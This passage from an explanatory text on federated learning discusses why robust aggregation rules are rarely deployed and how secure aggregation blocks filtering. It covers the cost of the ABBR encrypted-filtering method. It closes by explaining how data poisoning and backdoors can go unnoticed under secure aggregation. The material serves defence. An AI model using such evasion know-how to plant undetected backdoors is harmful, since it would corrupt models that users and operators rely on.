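In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that federated applications used in practice. Chen and colleagues list 14 software platforms, nine of them from industry, and only three of the 14 (two from industry) offer a robust rule such as Krum. They attribute the low uptake to complexity, added computation and the need for extra infrastructure. The list covers what the software offers, so operators may have added their own defences or left the available ones switched off.

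Privacy gives operators another reason to avoid robust rules. A server that receives individual updates may be able to reconstruct some of a user's data. Secure aggregation prevents this with cryptography that reveals only the sum of the updates. Four of the nine industry platforms on the list support it. From the sum, the server can calculate the mean, but not a median, Krum scores or the angle between one user's update and a trusted one. Without further cryptography, it cannot enforce norm bounding either, because it cannot measure the length of each update.

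A server can filter updates while they remain encrypted, but the process is slow. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such protocol took 14,840 seconds, or about four hours, for a single round with 32 users and the image network ResNet-18. Most of that time was spent computing distances between pairs of updates. At that rate, 500 rounds would take 86 days.

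Their own method, ABBR, divides each update into two secret shares and gives one to each of two servers, which must not collude. Both servers use the same random matrix to compress their shares to far fewer dimensions, then compute the distances in that smaller space. For n users and d parameters, compression reduces communication from order n²d to order n² log n. It also makes the distances less exact, so some false updates may pass the filter. ABBR limits their effect by clipping the updates that remain.

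Secure aggregation also makes an attack hard to notice. If the model gets worse, the operator cannot inspect individual updates to trace the change to a user. The operator may not even notice the decline. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that could have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. Without a reliable benchmark, the operator would assume the model could do no better. A backdoor is even harder to find, because ordinary tests seldom include the inputs that trigger it. A lack of public reports of poisoning would therefore be only weak evidence that nobody has tried it.
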